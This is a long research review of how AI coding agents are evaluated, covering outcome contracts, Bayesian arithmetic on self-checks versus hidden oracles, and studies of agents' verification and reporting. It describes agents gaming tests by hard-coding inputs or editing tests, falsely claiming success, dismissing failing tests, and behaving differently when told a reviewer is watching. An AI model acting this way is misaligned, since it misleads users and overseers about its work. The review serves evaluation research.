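*GroundEval* (2026) describes nearly the opposite order, in which software drafts a contract from an observed agent run and a person corrects it before anyone uses it for scoring. This is convenient, and the contract is meant to state what to check without prescribing the agent's steps. But the draft may omit anything the observed agent overlooked, so the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

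### When the agent helps to write the contract

In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes software that lets Claude build whole applications over several hours. A planning agent expands a short request into a specification, a second agent writes the code, and a third evaluates it. Before each stage of work, or "sprint", the coding agent proposes what it will build and how to verify success. The evaluating agent reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. The coding agent starts building only after they agree.

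These sprint contracts, which set out the agreed meaning of "done", turned a deliberately general specification into criteria the evaluator could test. In a project to build a video game maker, one sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The work failed if it fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria. The game in the finished program was playable, while the characters in a version built by a single agent didn't respond to the controls. However, the full system cost over 20 times as much, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the contracts from that of the planner or the evaluator.

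The weakness is that the coding agent helps choose its own test, so a misreading can end up in both the contract and the code. The agent may also propose criteria that are easy to meet and leave out the difficult cases. The criteria aren't held out, since the agent knows them and gets detailed feedback.

The evaluating agent can object, but it is also a language model and may have the same blind spots. In early runs, Claude found real problems as an evaluator, then decided they were minor and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer had to revise its instructions several times before its grading seemed reasonable, and the evaluator still missed some bugs.

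With a newer model, Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the whole application near the end. In a music program, the evaluator found that the record button didn't capture sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. It could compare the program with a specification that the coding agent hadn't written.

Anthropic didn't compare negotiated contracts with independent ones, so its post doesn't show how much the agent's involvement weakens a contract. Negotiation seems useful for planning the work. For the final verdict, it is safer to let the agent point out unclear terms but have someone else decide on them and freeze the contract. Orzechowski and colleagues have an operator write the terms from a template before the agent receives the task.

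### A contract for a database migration

Suppose a shop stores the prices of its 48,210 orders as text, such as "19.99", and wants an agent to convert each price to whole cents, so that 19.99 becomes 1999. The evaluators give the agent a copy of the database and the following contract, but keep their list of correct amounts hidden.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Success condition | All 48,210 orders are still there, and the new column `amount_cents` matches the evaluators' list for every order. |
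| Evidence | Only the oracle's own queries on a saved copy of the database count. The agent's messages and tests do not. |
| Moment of grading | The evaluators save the copy when the agent submits, or after 60 minutes if it hasn't. Later repairs don't count. |
| Allowed edits and protected state | The agent may add the new column and write one script. The original prices and all other tables must stay the same. |
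| Mandatory and weighted checks | The success condition and the protected state are mandatory. A reviewer also gives the script a weighted score for clarity and speed, which can't change the verdict. |
| Attempts | The agent has one attempt. The evaluators repeat an invalid run from a fresh copy, at most twice, and keep every run on record. |
| Cheating | Searching for the hidden list or tampering with the oracle is a failure, and the evaluators also record it as cheating. |
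| Invalid runs | A run is invalid if a fault that the agent didn't cause, according to the server log, prevents grading. |
| Precedence and disputes | The oracle's verdict is the result, and the evaluators store the self-report as data. The shop's database administrator, who built neither the agent nor the oracle, decides disputes. |

In a passing run, the agent looks through the prices before converting them and notices that large amounts contain a comma, as in "1,250.00". It writes a script that removes the commas, submits after 22 minutes and reports success. Every amount matches the hidden list, and nothing protected has changed.

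**A run can fail even when the agent's self-check passes.** Another agent's script stops reading at the comma, so "1,250.00" becomes 100 cents. The agent counts 48,210 orders, sees no empty values, checks 20 orders at random and finds them all correct. It reports success, but the oracle finds 312 wrong amounts, so the run fails.

The agent's checks were accurate as far as they went. But with so few errors among so many orders, a random sample of 20 will usually miss them all:

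(1 − 312/48,210)²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the agent's operator disputes the verdict, the administrator can compare the converted amounts with the original prices in the saved copy.

In a third run, a storage fault occurs while the evaluators are saving a copy of the database, and they can't read the copy. The agent has already reported that the migration succeeded and all its checks passed. That may well be true, but the evaluators have no admissible evidence for it. The server log shows that the fault also hit machines the agent never used, so they record the run as invalid and start again from a fresh copy. If the agent had caused the failure by filling the disk with ten spare copies of the orders table, they would have recorded a fail.

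## Theory: what a passed self-check is worth after an oracle failure

The contract for the price migration makes the oracle's verdict final, but that doesn't show the oracle is usually right when the self-check disagrees with it. Whether it is depends on how often each check makes mistakes.

### The odds that the work is right

The calculation needs four rates.

| Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | How often the oracle fails right work (its false-failure rate) |
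| d | How often the oracle fails wrong work (its detection rate) |
| c | How often the self-check passes right work |
| m | How often the self-check passes wrong work |

Suppose the oracle fails a run that the self-check passed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, starts from the prior odds, meaning the odds that the work was right before either check ran. It then multiplies them by one factor for each verdict. Each factor is the chance of that verdict on right work divided by its chance on wrong work:

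odds that the work is right = prior odds × f/d × c/m

A useful oracle fails wrong work more often than right work, so f/d is below 1 and lowers the odds that the work is right. A useful self-check has c/m above 1, which raises them again. If the resulting odds are above 1, the work is more likely right than wrong, and overriding the oracle is the better choice.

Multiplying the factors assumes the two checks make mistakes independently. Among runs where the work is correct, the self-check must pass equally often whether the oracle passes or fails, and the same must hold among runs where the work is wrong. Real checks may well violate this assumption.

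*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for the self-check. The self-checks of ten agents doing command-line tasks passed 90.25% of right work and found no error in 38.57% of wrong work, so c/m is 0.9025/0.3857, or 2.34. The other values here are made up. Half of all work is assumed to be right, which makes the prior odds 1, and the oracle is assumed to fail 95% of wrong work. The results are therefore illustrative, not measured, as are those of the other worked examples below.

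If the oracle wrongly fails 5% of right work, the odds that the work is right are 1 × 0.05/0.95 × 2.34 ≈ 0.12, or an 11% chance. The passed self-check about doubles the chance from 5%, but the oracle is still right about nine times in ten. If the oracle wrongly fails 30% of right work, the chance rises to 42%. Overriding the oracle is more likely to be right than wrong only when the oracle wrongly fails more than 0.95/2.34, or about 41%, of right work.

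A factor of 2.34 may be too high. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages. The hidden fail-to-pass tests passed in 50.4% of all stages, and in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing. The odds of passing the hidden tests were therefore (0.527/0.473)/(0.504/0.496), or about 1.10, times as high in those stages as in all stages. This calculation treats the hidden tests as always right, so the true factor could be somewhat larger.

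| Self-check factor c/m | Chance the work is right, f = 0.05 | Chance the work is right, f = 0.30 | Override is the better bet above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34 | 11% | 42% | f ≈ 0.41 |
| 1.10 | 5% | 26% | f ≈ 0.86 |

"Better bet" here assumes that a false pass and a false failure are equally harmful. If a false pass does four times as much harm as a false failure, an override makes sense only when the chance that the work is right exceeds 80%.

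The factor can even fall below 1. Cuadron and Gupta had models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on correct human code and on wrong code that the same model had written. GPT-5.6's suites passed the correct code 30% of the time and the wrong code 49% of the time, so a pass would have been evidence against the code. The wrong code came from only 10 projects, and the margin of error is wide. An agent testing its own code is also less likely to reject correct code because of someone else's design choices. Still, nobody should assume without measuring that a passing test is even weak evidence of success.

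### Rescue and veto

An evaluator can combine the self-check with the oracle in two ways: accept work that the oracle failed if the self-check passed it (an override), or reject work that the oracle passed if the self-check failed it (a veto). With the same rates, f = 0.05, and 1,000 runs, half of them correct, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected | Mistakes in 1,000 runs |
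|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle alone | 5% | 5% | 50 |
| Self-check alone | 39% | 10% | 242 |
| Self-check pass rescues an oracle failure | 42% | 0.5% | 211 |
| Self-check failure vetoes an oracle pass | 2% | 14% | 81 |

Under the rescue rule, evaluators reject wrong work only if it fails both checks, so they accept 1 − d(1 − m) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.6143, or about 42% of it. That is more than with the self-check alone, because wrong work can now pass either check. The rule changes the result of 206 runs, correctly restoring 23 and recording 183 true failures as successes.

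The veto lets through (1 − d)m of the wrong work, about 2%, but it rejects 1 − (1 − f)c of the right work, about 14%. It makes more mistakes in total than the oracle alone. It could still make sense for a system such as payments, where accepting wrong work does far more harm than repeating right work.

The two rules also create different incentives. An agent can't raise its score by vetoing its own work. Under the rescue rule, an agent whose self-check passed everything would have c = m = 1 and a perfect score, whatever it had done. Luo and colleagues measured their rates when the agents' checks did not affect the score. Developers who tuned agents under a rescue rule would probably make those rates worse.

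### When the work and its test share an error

The rate m is an average, and some kinds of wrong work pass the self-check far more often than others. The obvious example is when an agent misreads the task and writes tests that repeat the misreading. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that this can happen without any attempt to game the tests. For work like this, m is close to 1, so a pass is almost no evidence that the work is correct.

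Authors who work separately can also make the same errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same anti-missile program without discussing it, then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

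One shared mistake involved checking whether three radar points lie on a straight line. The angle they form can then be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused any of the shared faults. The students had found the same parts of the problem hard. Someone who forgets a case while writing the code will probably also forget to test it.

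Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs' failures were independent. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous as well as hard. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131.

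The benefit seems to shrink when the opinions come from similar sources. In Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, groups of model-written programs achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, while groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

These experiments compare programs with other programs. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied tests directly. They collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. In the notation above, seeing the code first raised m from 75% to about 86%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.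 Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept the faults hardest to catch.

However, self-checks probably miss wrong work more often because they test too little than because they repeat the code's errors. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 failed attempts at engineering simulations. The agent's tests didn't cover enough in 73.1% of them and contained the same error as its code in 28.5% (an attempt could have both problems). Sion and April found no shared misreadings in their study, where the programs were correct and the agent's tests were weak because they left out interactions between features.

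Older research raised similar doubts about models that judge themselves. Sion and April cite findings that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and that models acting as judges favoured their own writing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that this favouritism grew stronger as models got better at recognising their own output. These results mostly no longer apply to coding agents, because an agent that runs its code gets feedback from real error messages. However, the rates in Luo and colleagues come from agents that run their code, and these still missed almost four errors in ten.

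If the other rates are right, a lack of independence between the oracle and the self-check could raise the 11% figure to at most 13%. At f = 0.05, the oracle fails 5% of right work, so at most 5% of right work can end up in dispute. The self-check passes 38.57% of wrong work. Even if that includes all of the 5% of wrong work that the oracle passes, at least 33.57% of wrong work must end up in dispute. With equal amounts of right and wrong work, the odds that disputed work is right are therefore at most 0.05/0.3357, which is a probability of 13%.

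At f = 0.30 the same reasoning gives a maximum of 47%. Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but the conclusion in these examples doesn't depend on it.

### When the agent stops because its check passed

Luo and colleagues recorded each agent's first check of its first complete attempt. After a failed check, an agent normally changes its work and checks again until the check passes. Sion and April argue that a test that ends this loop works as a reward, because the agent can stop at any program that passes, and far more programs pass than are correct.

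Suppose agents make 100 attempts, of which 50 are right. At the rates from Luo and colleagues, the first check flags about 31 of the wrong attempts and 5 of the right ones. The agents in that study repaired about half of the errors they detected, so suppose they fix 15 of the 31. They keep adjusting the other flagged attempts until the check passes, without changing which ones are right. They then submit all 100 with a passing self-check, and 65 are right.

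Self-checking raised the share of right work from 50% to 65%. But every submission now has a final pass, so the pass no longer helps to distinguish right submissions from wrong ones. Both c and m are now 1, and so is c/m. Starting from a prior of 65% and then multiplying by 2.34 counts the same evidence twice. At f = 0.05, this mistake gives a 19% chance that a disputed submission is right, instead of the correct 9%.

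A passed check is weaker evidence the more times an agent has retried it. If an agent retries a check until it passes, and each try is independent, wrong work has a 77% chance of passing within three tries and a 91% chance within five. Right work almost always passes by then, so c/m falls from 2.34 for one try to 1.30 for three and 1.10 for five. A real agent's second check depends on its first, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. They suggest that evaluators should record how many times an agent checked its work as well as the final result.

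*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes tests, then revises both code and tests until the code passes. In most of its failures, the finished code passed the agent's tests but failed the held-out ones. Often the agent's tests never exercised the faulty behaviour, so no failing test prompted the agent to fix it. Less often, the agent discarded valid tests or changed correct code to satisfy a bad test; these cases made up less than 10% of the failures.

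### When developers reuse the oracle

Developers who tune an agent against the oracle also make the oracle less independent of the agent. If 100 systems each solve half of all tasks in the long run, and a developer tests them on the same 100 hidden tasks and keeps the best, luck alone will give the winner a score of about 62% on average. On fresh tasks it will score about 50%. The gap is smaller if the systems tend to succeed on the same tasks, as versions of one agent usually do.

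A developer who tries 100 versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the highest scorer is running this experiment. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives examples from a program that recognises songs in concert recordings. If the developer sees which songs the program confuses, adds a feature and tests it on the same recordings, the hidden answers have influenced the program without entering its training data. The same happens if the developer changes a threshold, leaves out awkward recordings or stops when the score looks good.

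Meiklejohn argues that test results stop being independent evidence only for the claim they helped to shape. Once someone has used a recording to tune the song recogniser, it can't provide independent evidence about the recogniser again, even if a different agent reruns the test, but it can still be used for debugging or for an unrelated question about crowd noise. Meiklejohn proposes debugging freely on the opened recordings, keeping a small sealed set to test one frozen version of the program, and collecting new evidence from future concerts.

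Reusing an oracle weakens the evidence from its passes much more than the evidence from its failures. Tuning selects for work that the oracle accepts, including wrong work, so d falls. Suppose it falls from 0.95 to 0.70 while f stays at 0.05. An oracle pass then multiplies the odds that the work is right by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, down from 0.95/0.05, or 19. But if the oracle fails the work and the self-check passes it, the chance that the work is right rises only from 11% to 14%. Reuse is therefore a good reason to doubt reported successes, but it does little to justify overriding failures.

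### When the oracle is poor or the agent is good

Someone defending the agent can turn the formula around. If the oracle fails enough right work, the formula itself favours the override. The same is true if the agent is good enough, because strong prior odds can outweigh an oracle failure. The override becomes the better bet when

f > d × (m/c) × (share of work that is wrong / share that is right)

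| Share of work that is right beforehand | Break-even f with c/m = 2.34 | Break-even f with c/m = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 86% |
| 70% | 17% | 37% |
| 80% | 10% | 22% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 10% |

This is a serious objection. If an agent is right 90% of the time, even an oracle that wrongly fails only 1 in 20 correct runs can be a worse guide than the self-check. An agent this good has probably corrected its work until its checks passed, so the lower factor is more realistic, but 10% is still a plausible error rate for a set of hidden tests. The 90% figure also usually comes from earlier runs that an oracle graded.

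The arithmetic is correct, but it needs a value for f, and the self-check can't supply one. Suppose evaluators collect these results from 1,000 runs:

| | Self-check passes | Self-check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Oracle passes** | 438 | 62 |
| **Oracle fails** | 206 | 294 |

In the earlier example, half the work is right, the oracle wrongly fails 5% of the right work, and the self-check passes 39% of the wrong work. Only 23 of the 206 disputed runs are right.

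The same table would also result if 69% of the work were right, the oracle wrongly failed 30% of that right work, and the self-check missed 6% of the wrong work, with d and c unchanged. In that case, 187 of the 206 disputed runs would be right. An override would be correct 11% of the time in the first case and 91% in this one, and the evaluators can't tell from the table which case they are in.

More runs wouldn't help, because they would only make the same four numbers more precise. The four numbers must add up to the total, so only three are independent, while the formula has five unknowns: the prior, f, d, c and m. The agent's confidence doesn't help either, since the agent would be equally confident in both cases.

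Evaluators therefore have to measure f separately. They can run the oracle on solutions independently confirmed to be right and count how many it fails. Or they can examine the work in a random sample of disputed runs, which directly estimates the share of disputed runs in which the work is right.

A third party should check an oracle for false failures, because the oracle's author is badly placed to find them. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines oracles that AI agents both wrote and tested. In eight of the 16 faulty oracles it examines, the agent had tried only solutions that the faulty condition already allowed. One oracle, for a bug in the Python web framework Django, was too strict about which files a patch could change. Its author's test patch passed because it changed a permitted file, and more tests of the same kind would have passed too. Rejecting a bad patch was little evidence that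 the oracle worked, because it might have rejected the patch for the wrong reason.

*FEATUREARC* includes a review close to the kind needed. One of its authors examined 60 stages in which the agent's code passed the agent's own tests, which addressed every requirement, but failed the hidden tests. In all 60, the first hidden-test expectation that the code failed had a basis in the specifications or the original code, which suggests that false failures were rare. However, the team had already removed seven defective tasks from its 100 candidates, and the reviewer had helped build the benchmark.

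Even if a third party finds a high f, a general override is a crude remedy. With even prior odds, c/m = 2.34 and f = 0.45, the override is just past break-even, and 47% of the failures it reverses are wrong work. Repairing the faulty tests and regrading every run would correct the false failures without passing that wrong work. It would also help agents that did the work correctly but doubted it.

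## Observation: agents' own checks and reports compared with hidden grading

The self-check rates in the worked examples came from two studies that graded real agents with tests the agents couldn't see. Their results seem to conflict on what a failing self-check means. Neither study settles what agents tell their users when the work is done, but other researchers have compared those reports with the outcome or with the agents' own records.

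### The first check of a complete attempt

Luo and colleagues ran each of ten agents three times on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Three language models then read the record of each run and marked the first point at which the agent could have submitted a complete attempt. Luo and colleagues replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the result with the benchmark's official tests. The three models also classified what the agent's next round of checks showed. The agent's check can therefore be compared with the official tests on the same attempt, and the final solution has an official grade as well.

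In one task, an agent using the model GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When the agent compiled its first complete proof, Coq reported an error at line 13, where the agent had applied an assumption in the wrong direction. The agent rewrote that step, compiled the proof without errors and stopped. Its final solution passed the official tests. The self-check worked well because the agent didn't write the compiler, but many tasks have no such tool.

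| Measure | Average of the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Complete attempts that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| First attempts that were right | 31.9% |
| Wrong first attempts in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| Passed checks where the work was right | 51.5% |
| Final solutions that were right | 57.3% |

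Agents almost always checked their work, although the software they ran in didn't tell them to. The errors these checks found were nearly always real. A passed check raised the chance that the work was right from 32% to 52%, so it was useful evidence but far from proof.

The labelling rules counted a round of checks as passed if at least one check gave a good result and none gave a bad one, so confirming that a file exists could be enough. They counted a check as finding an error if its output showed one, even if the agent overlooked it at first, so agents may have noticed fewer than 61.4% of their errors. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three models' labels were right in only 77% to 87% of cases.

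Stronger models didn't find a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its wrong attempts, compared with 70% for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, probably because GPT-5.5 got the easy parts right and made subtler mistakes. GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors it found, while Qwen3.5-9B fixed 24%. Work that passed the model's own checks was also more often right for GPT-5.5 (64%, compared with 30%), mainly because more of its work was right to begin with.

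Between the first attempt and the final solution, average accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points. Luo and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that weren't allowed to check their work, so they can't tell how much of this gain came from checking and how much from working longer. For GLM-5.2, repairs of errors found in the first round of checks explain only about 22 of the 34 points it gained. The other 12 or so points must have come from wrong attempts that the agent at first found nothing wrong with and corrected later.

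Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model took over the smaller one's attempt, checked it and repaired it. Accuracy on TerminalBench rose by 10 to 17 points. About half of the gain was already present in the first attempts, so the training did more than teach the models to check. Still, the result suggests that training could reduce the weaknesses in the table.

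### The last test before the agent stops

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang and colleagues took 73 tasks from the histories of 53 open-source projects. Each task follows one software feature through 2 to 10 stages, for a total of 263 stages. In one task, the first stage adds a function that starts a program run. The second adds a function that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and so depends on the first. The agent works through the stages in one session, building on its own code. As in BOBA-Bench, it never learns whether the hidden tests passed.

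Ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted every task. They completed 62.7% of first stages but only 28.5% of whole features.

The agent's last test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When an earlier stage had failed, only 24.5% of stages with a passing last test passed the hidden tests. The work itself became much worse after a failure, so this drop doesn't show that self-tests became much less reliable.

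| Previous stage | All next stages that passed the hidden tests | Next stages that passed them when the agent's last test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

Knowing that the agent's last test passed adds one or two points in either row. Knowing whether the previous stage passed makes a difference of nearly 48 points, but only the hidden tests show whether it passed, and the agent can't see them. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so the agents' main difficulty was finding old errors.

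Agents seldom looked for them. The nine agents that ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, made only 4% to 18% more tool calls after a failed stage than after a successful one. About 15% of Claude Opus 5.5's calls were for testing in both cases.

An agent's last test failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent dismissed the failure, claiming that it was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Agents could easily have checked whether a failure had existed before by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%).

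Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of stages with a failing last test still passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests. But those tests cover only the new behaviour, so they could miss cases where an agent broke an older function and dismissed the resulting failure.

More thorough testing helped somewhat. The hidden tests passed in 54.9% of stages where the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, and in 42.1% where they covered only some. Most failures in the thoroughly checked stages came after an earlier failure that the agent hadn't noticed. But in 239 stages with no earlier failure, the agent tested every criterion and its own tests passed, yet the hidden tests failed. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or unfinished work in 24.3%.

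In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests couldn't run because they didn't compile with the agent's code. The agent was responsible in 228 of these, often because it had left out a function or defined one with the wrong inputs. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the specification for the current stage or an earlier one. An agent's own tests are unlikely to catch this, because they call the functions by the names the agent chose.

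Tencent's Hunyuan team built *FEATUREARC* and entered its own unreleased model, which had the third-best score on whole features. Language models labelled how the agents tested their work. The first author labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them 89% to 97% of the time. Passing self-tests was only weakly related to hidden results across all ten agents, so this finding doesn't depend on how well the Tencent model did.

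### Why failing checks look reliable in one study and not the other

A failing self-check was right 92.7% of the time on TerminalBench. In *FEATUREARC*, only about 55% of the stages whose last test failed also failed the hidden tests.

Little of the gap arises because the agents on TerminalBench started with more wrong work, which makes any error report more likely to be true. After checking their work, these agents reported errors in 61.4% of wrong attempts and at most 10% of right ones. If half the attempts had been right, as in *FEATUREARC*, a reported error would still have been real about 86% of the time.

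Timing probably matters more. Suppose an agent's first test run shows ten failures, eight from bugs in its code and two from tests that need a database the test machine doesn't have. The agent fixes the eight bugs and stops with two tests still failing. The failing result correctly indicated wrong work at the first check, but by the last check the work is right and the tests fail only because the database is missing.

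Passes become less informative in the same way, as the probability calculation predicted. A pass at the first check on TerminalBench raised the chance of success by about 20 points, while a pass at the last check in *FEATUREARC* raised it by 2.3 points.

The tasks, models and labels also differed, and nobody has applied both measurements to the same runs.

### Success reported on failed tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for a run in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the environment's state shows that it hasn't.

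Advani analyzed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Of these, 1,730 had failed. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the last message. It labelled phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" as claims of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as honest failures. A person who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

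The sorting was easier with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps for payments, music and shopping. Its agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret any messages.

| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, shop | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
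| AppWorld, failed runs with an informative status | 1,879 | 76% |

These figures are shares of failed runs. False successes make up 6% of all tau2-bench runs. Among failed runs, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. In its long chains of reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

The AppWorld figure is the highest but the least representative. It covers models from the GPT-4o era and only two of the four agent designs. Advani excluded the other two because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. The figure also omits another 3,120 runs because the agent never wrote a status.

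In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the phone or the account independently of the agent. That might explain the 3%, since an agent is less likely to claim a repair when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The tasks also differ in other ways, and 15 false successes in one setting are not enough to confirm it.

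The tau2-bench labels also depend on the benchmark's oracle, which compares the final state with one target. If the agent changed the reservation but chose the wrong seat, "your reservation has been updated" would be true, but the run could still count as a false success. The label means that the message sounded successful and the task failed, not necessarily that the agent said something untrue.

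### Honest mistakes and false statements

A failed task doesn't make the agent's report false, and a false report doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Telling these apart requires the record of what the agent had seen before it wrote the report. Take the price migration in which the oracle found 312 wrong amounts:

| What the agent had seen | What it reported | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
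| 20 sampled prices, all correct | "I checked 20 prices and they were correct." | Accurate, although the migration failed |
| 20 sampled prices, all correct | "All 48,210 prices are correct." | More than the evidence supports, possibly an honest mistake |
| An error message listing 312 prices | "All 48,210 prices are correct." | False, and contradicted by the agent's own record |

The oracle fails all three runs. It can't distinguish between them because it checks only the database. Even the last case might be due to confusion. The browser agent that logged itself out saw the evidence but took the Login link as a sign of success, which looks more like a mistake than a lie.

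Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, applied this kind of test to real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations that developers chose to log in public projects. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it. These sessions have no hidden tests, so the evidence is the agent's commands, their output and what was discovered later.

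To find clear examples, Yang and colleagues looked for claims that the agent had corrected or admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. They could classify 339 of these claims. In 235 (69.3%), the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The other categories were misreported observations (13.3%), faulty technical explanations (12.4%) and evidence credited to the wrong thing (8.3%), and some claims fell into more than one category.

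In one session, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and stated that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code threw away every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had edited the program, but it had inferred from the edit that the tables would exist without checking.

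An agent can also give a wrong report after its tests pass. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to a different place from the one the user's pull request was tracking, so the pull request still lacked them. A third agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to one line, which showed that the checker had examined 236 files and applied no fixes. That line didn't show whether the files had errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

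Dealing with such claims took a median of three further messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages, compared with 18% in other sessions, though the broken software may have annoyed them as much as the report did.

The 69.3% is a share of problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so it doesn't measure how common such problems are, and it probably leaves out errors that are hard to notice. To estimate how common they are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 reports. They found that 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. One researcher labelled the reports and a second verified the labels. The sample covers early adopters working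 in public projects, so the figure could differ for company code.

The 37.2% includes sessions where only the agent's report was wrong, so it does not mean that the work failed in more than a third of sessions. In one session, the agent created four new to-do files correctly but reported 14 pending items when there were 10. That error may matter much less to a user than a false claim that a security fix is live.

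*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents on request. Both the builders and the agents they delivered claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise. When building an agent from scratch, a builder could test its work on two example cases. Runs that ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on these averaged 9.9 on six held-out cases. A report of success after a score of 90 could easily have been an honest mistake, though the builder had the full written requirements and could have tested the parts that the examples left out. That explanation is less plausible when the builder's own log had already shown a crash.

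### Agents that admit the problem

Agents can also report failure honestly. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, coding tasks that no program could complete because one test contradicted another. The model had to submit its work as "done" or "not done" with a short report. It never hid the failure in 36 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of hiding could still be as high as about 8%, and the tasks were simple and came from six templates.

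The prompt changed what the model did and what it disclosed. When the prompt allowed it to edit the tests, the model reported "not done" in 3 of 12 runs. In the other 9, it changed the contradictory test, reported "done" and mentioned the change. When the prompt ruled out editing tests and told the model to say so if the tests couldn't all pass, it reported "not done" in all 12 runs. Another 12 runs kept the ban on editing but dropped the instruction to say so, and half of them included a warning that "not done" would block a release. The model reported "done" in 4 of these runs but disclosed the problem each time.

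Ghosh read the model's reports as well as its actions, and counted the 9 runs with edited tests as disclosed. An evaluator who looked only at the actions would have counted those runs as lies. Ghosh's classification seems fair, though some of the reports made the model's behavior look better than it was. In one, the model described the edit as a typo fix, which tells the user that the test has changed but not that the task was impossible.

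Ghosh then tried larger models on programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer. The only way to pass was to treat that input as a special case. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 did this in 55 runs, most of them Sonnet's. In each run, the visible tests passed and the hidden original tests failed. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55. One wrote that its code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input".

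Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the special case in any of their 52 such runs before being asked. In most of them they had written no visible text, so they hadn't made a false claim either. But submitting work that passes the tests suggests to the user that it is right, and a user who asked nothing further would not have learned about the special case. Explicitly asking for a report takes little effort and, in this experiment, was enough to get the models to disclose it.

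These models had nothing obvious to gain by hiding the special case, because they were questioned after the task was over. An agent that expects a bad report to have consequences for it might answer differently. Telling Sonnet in advance that an AI reviewer would read the session reduced the number of special cases on the same 60 tasks from 22 to 8.

### Finding false reports without the hidden tests

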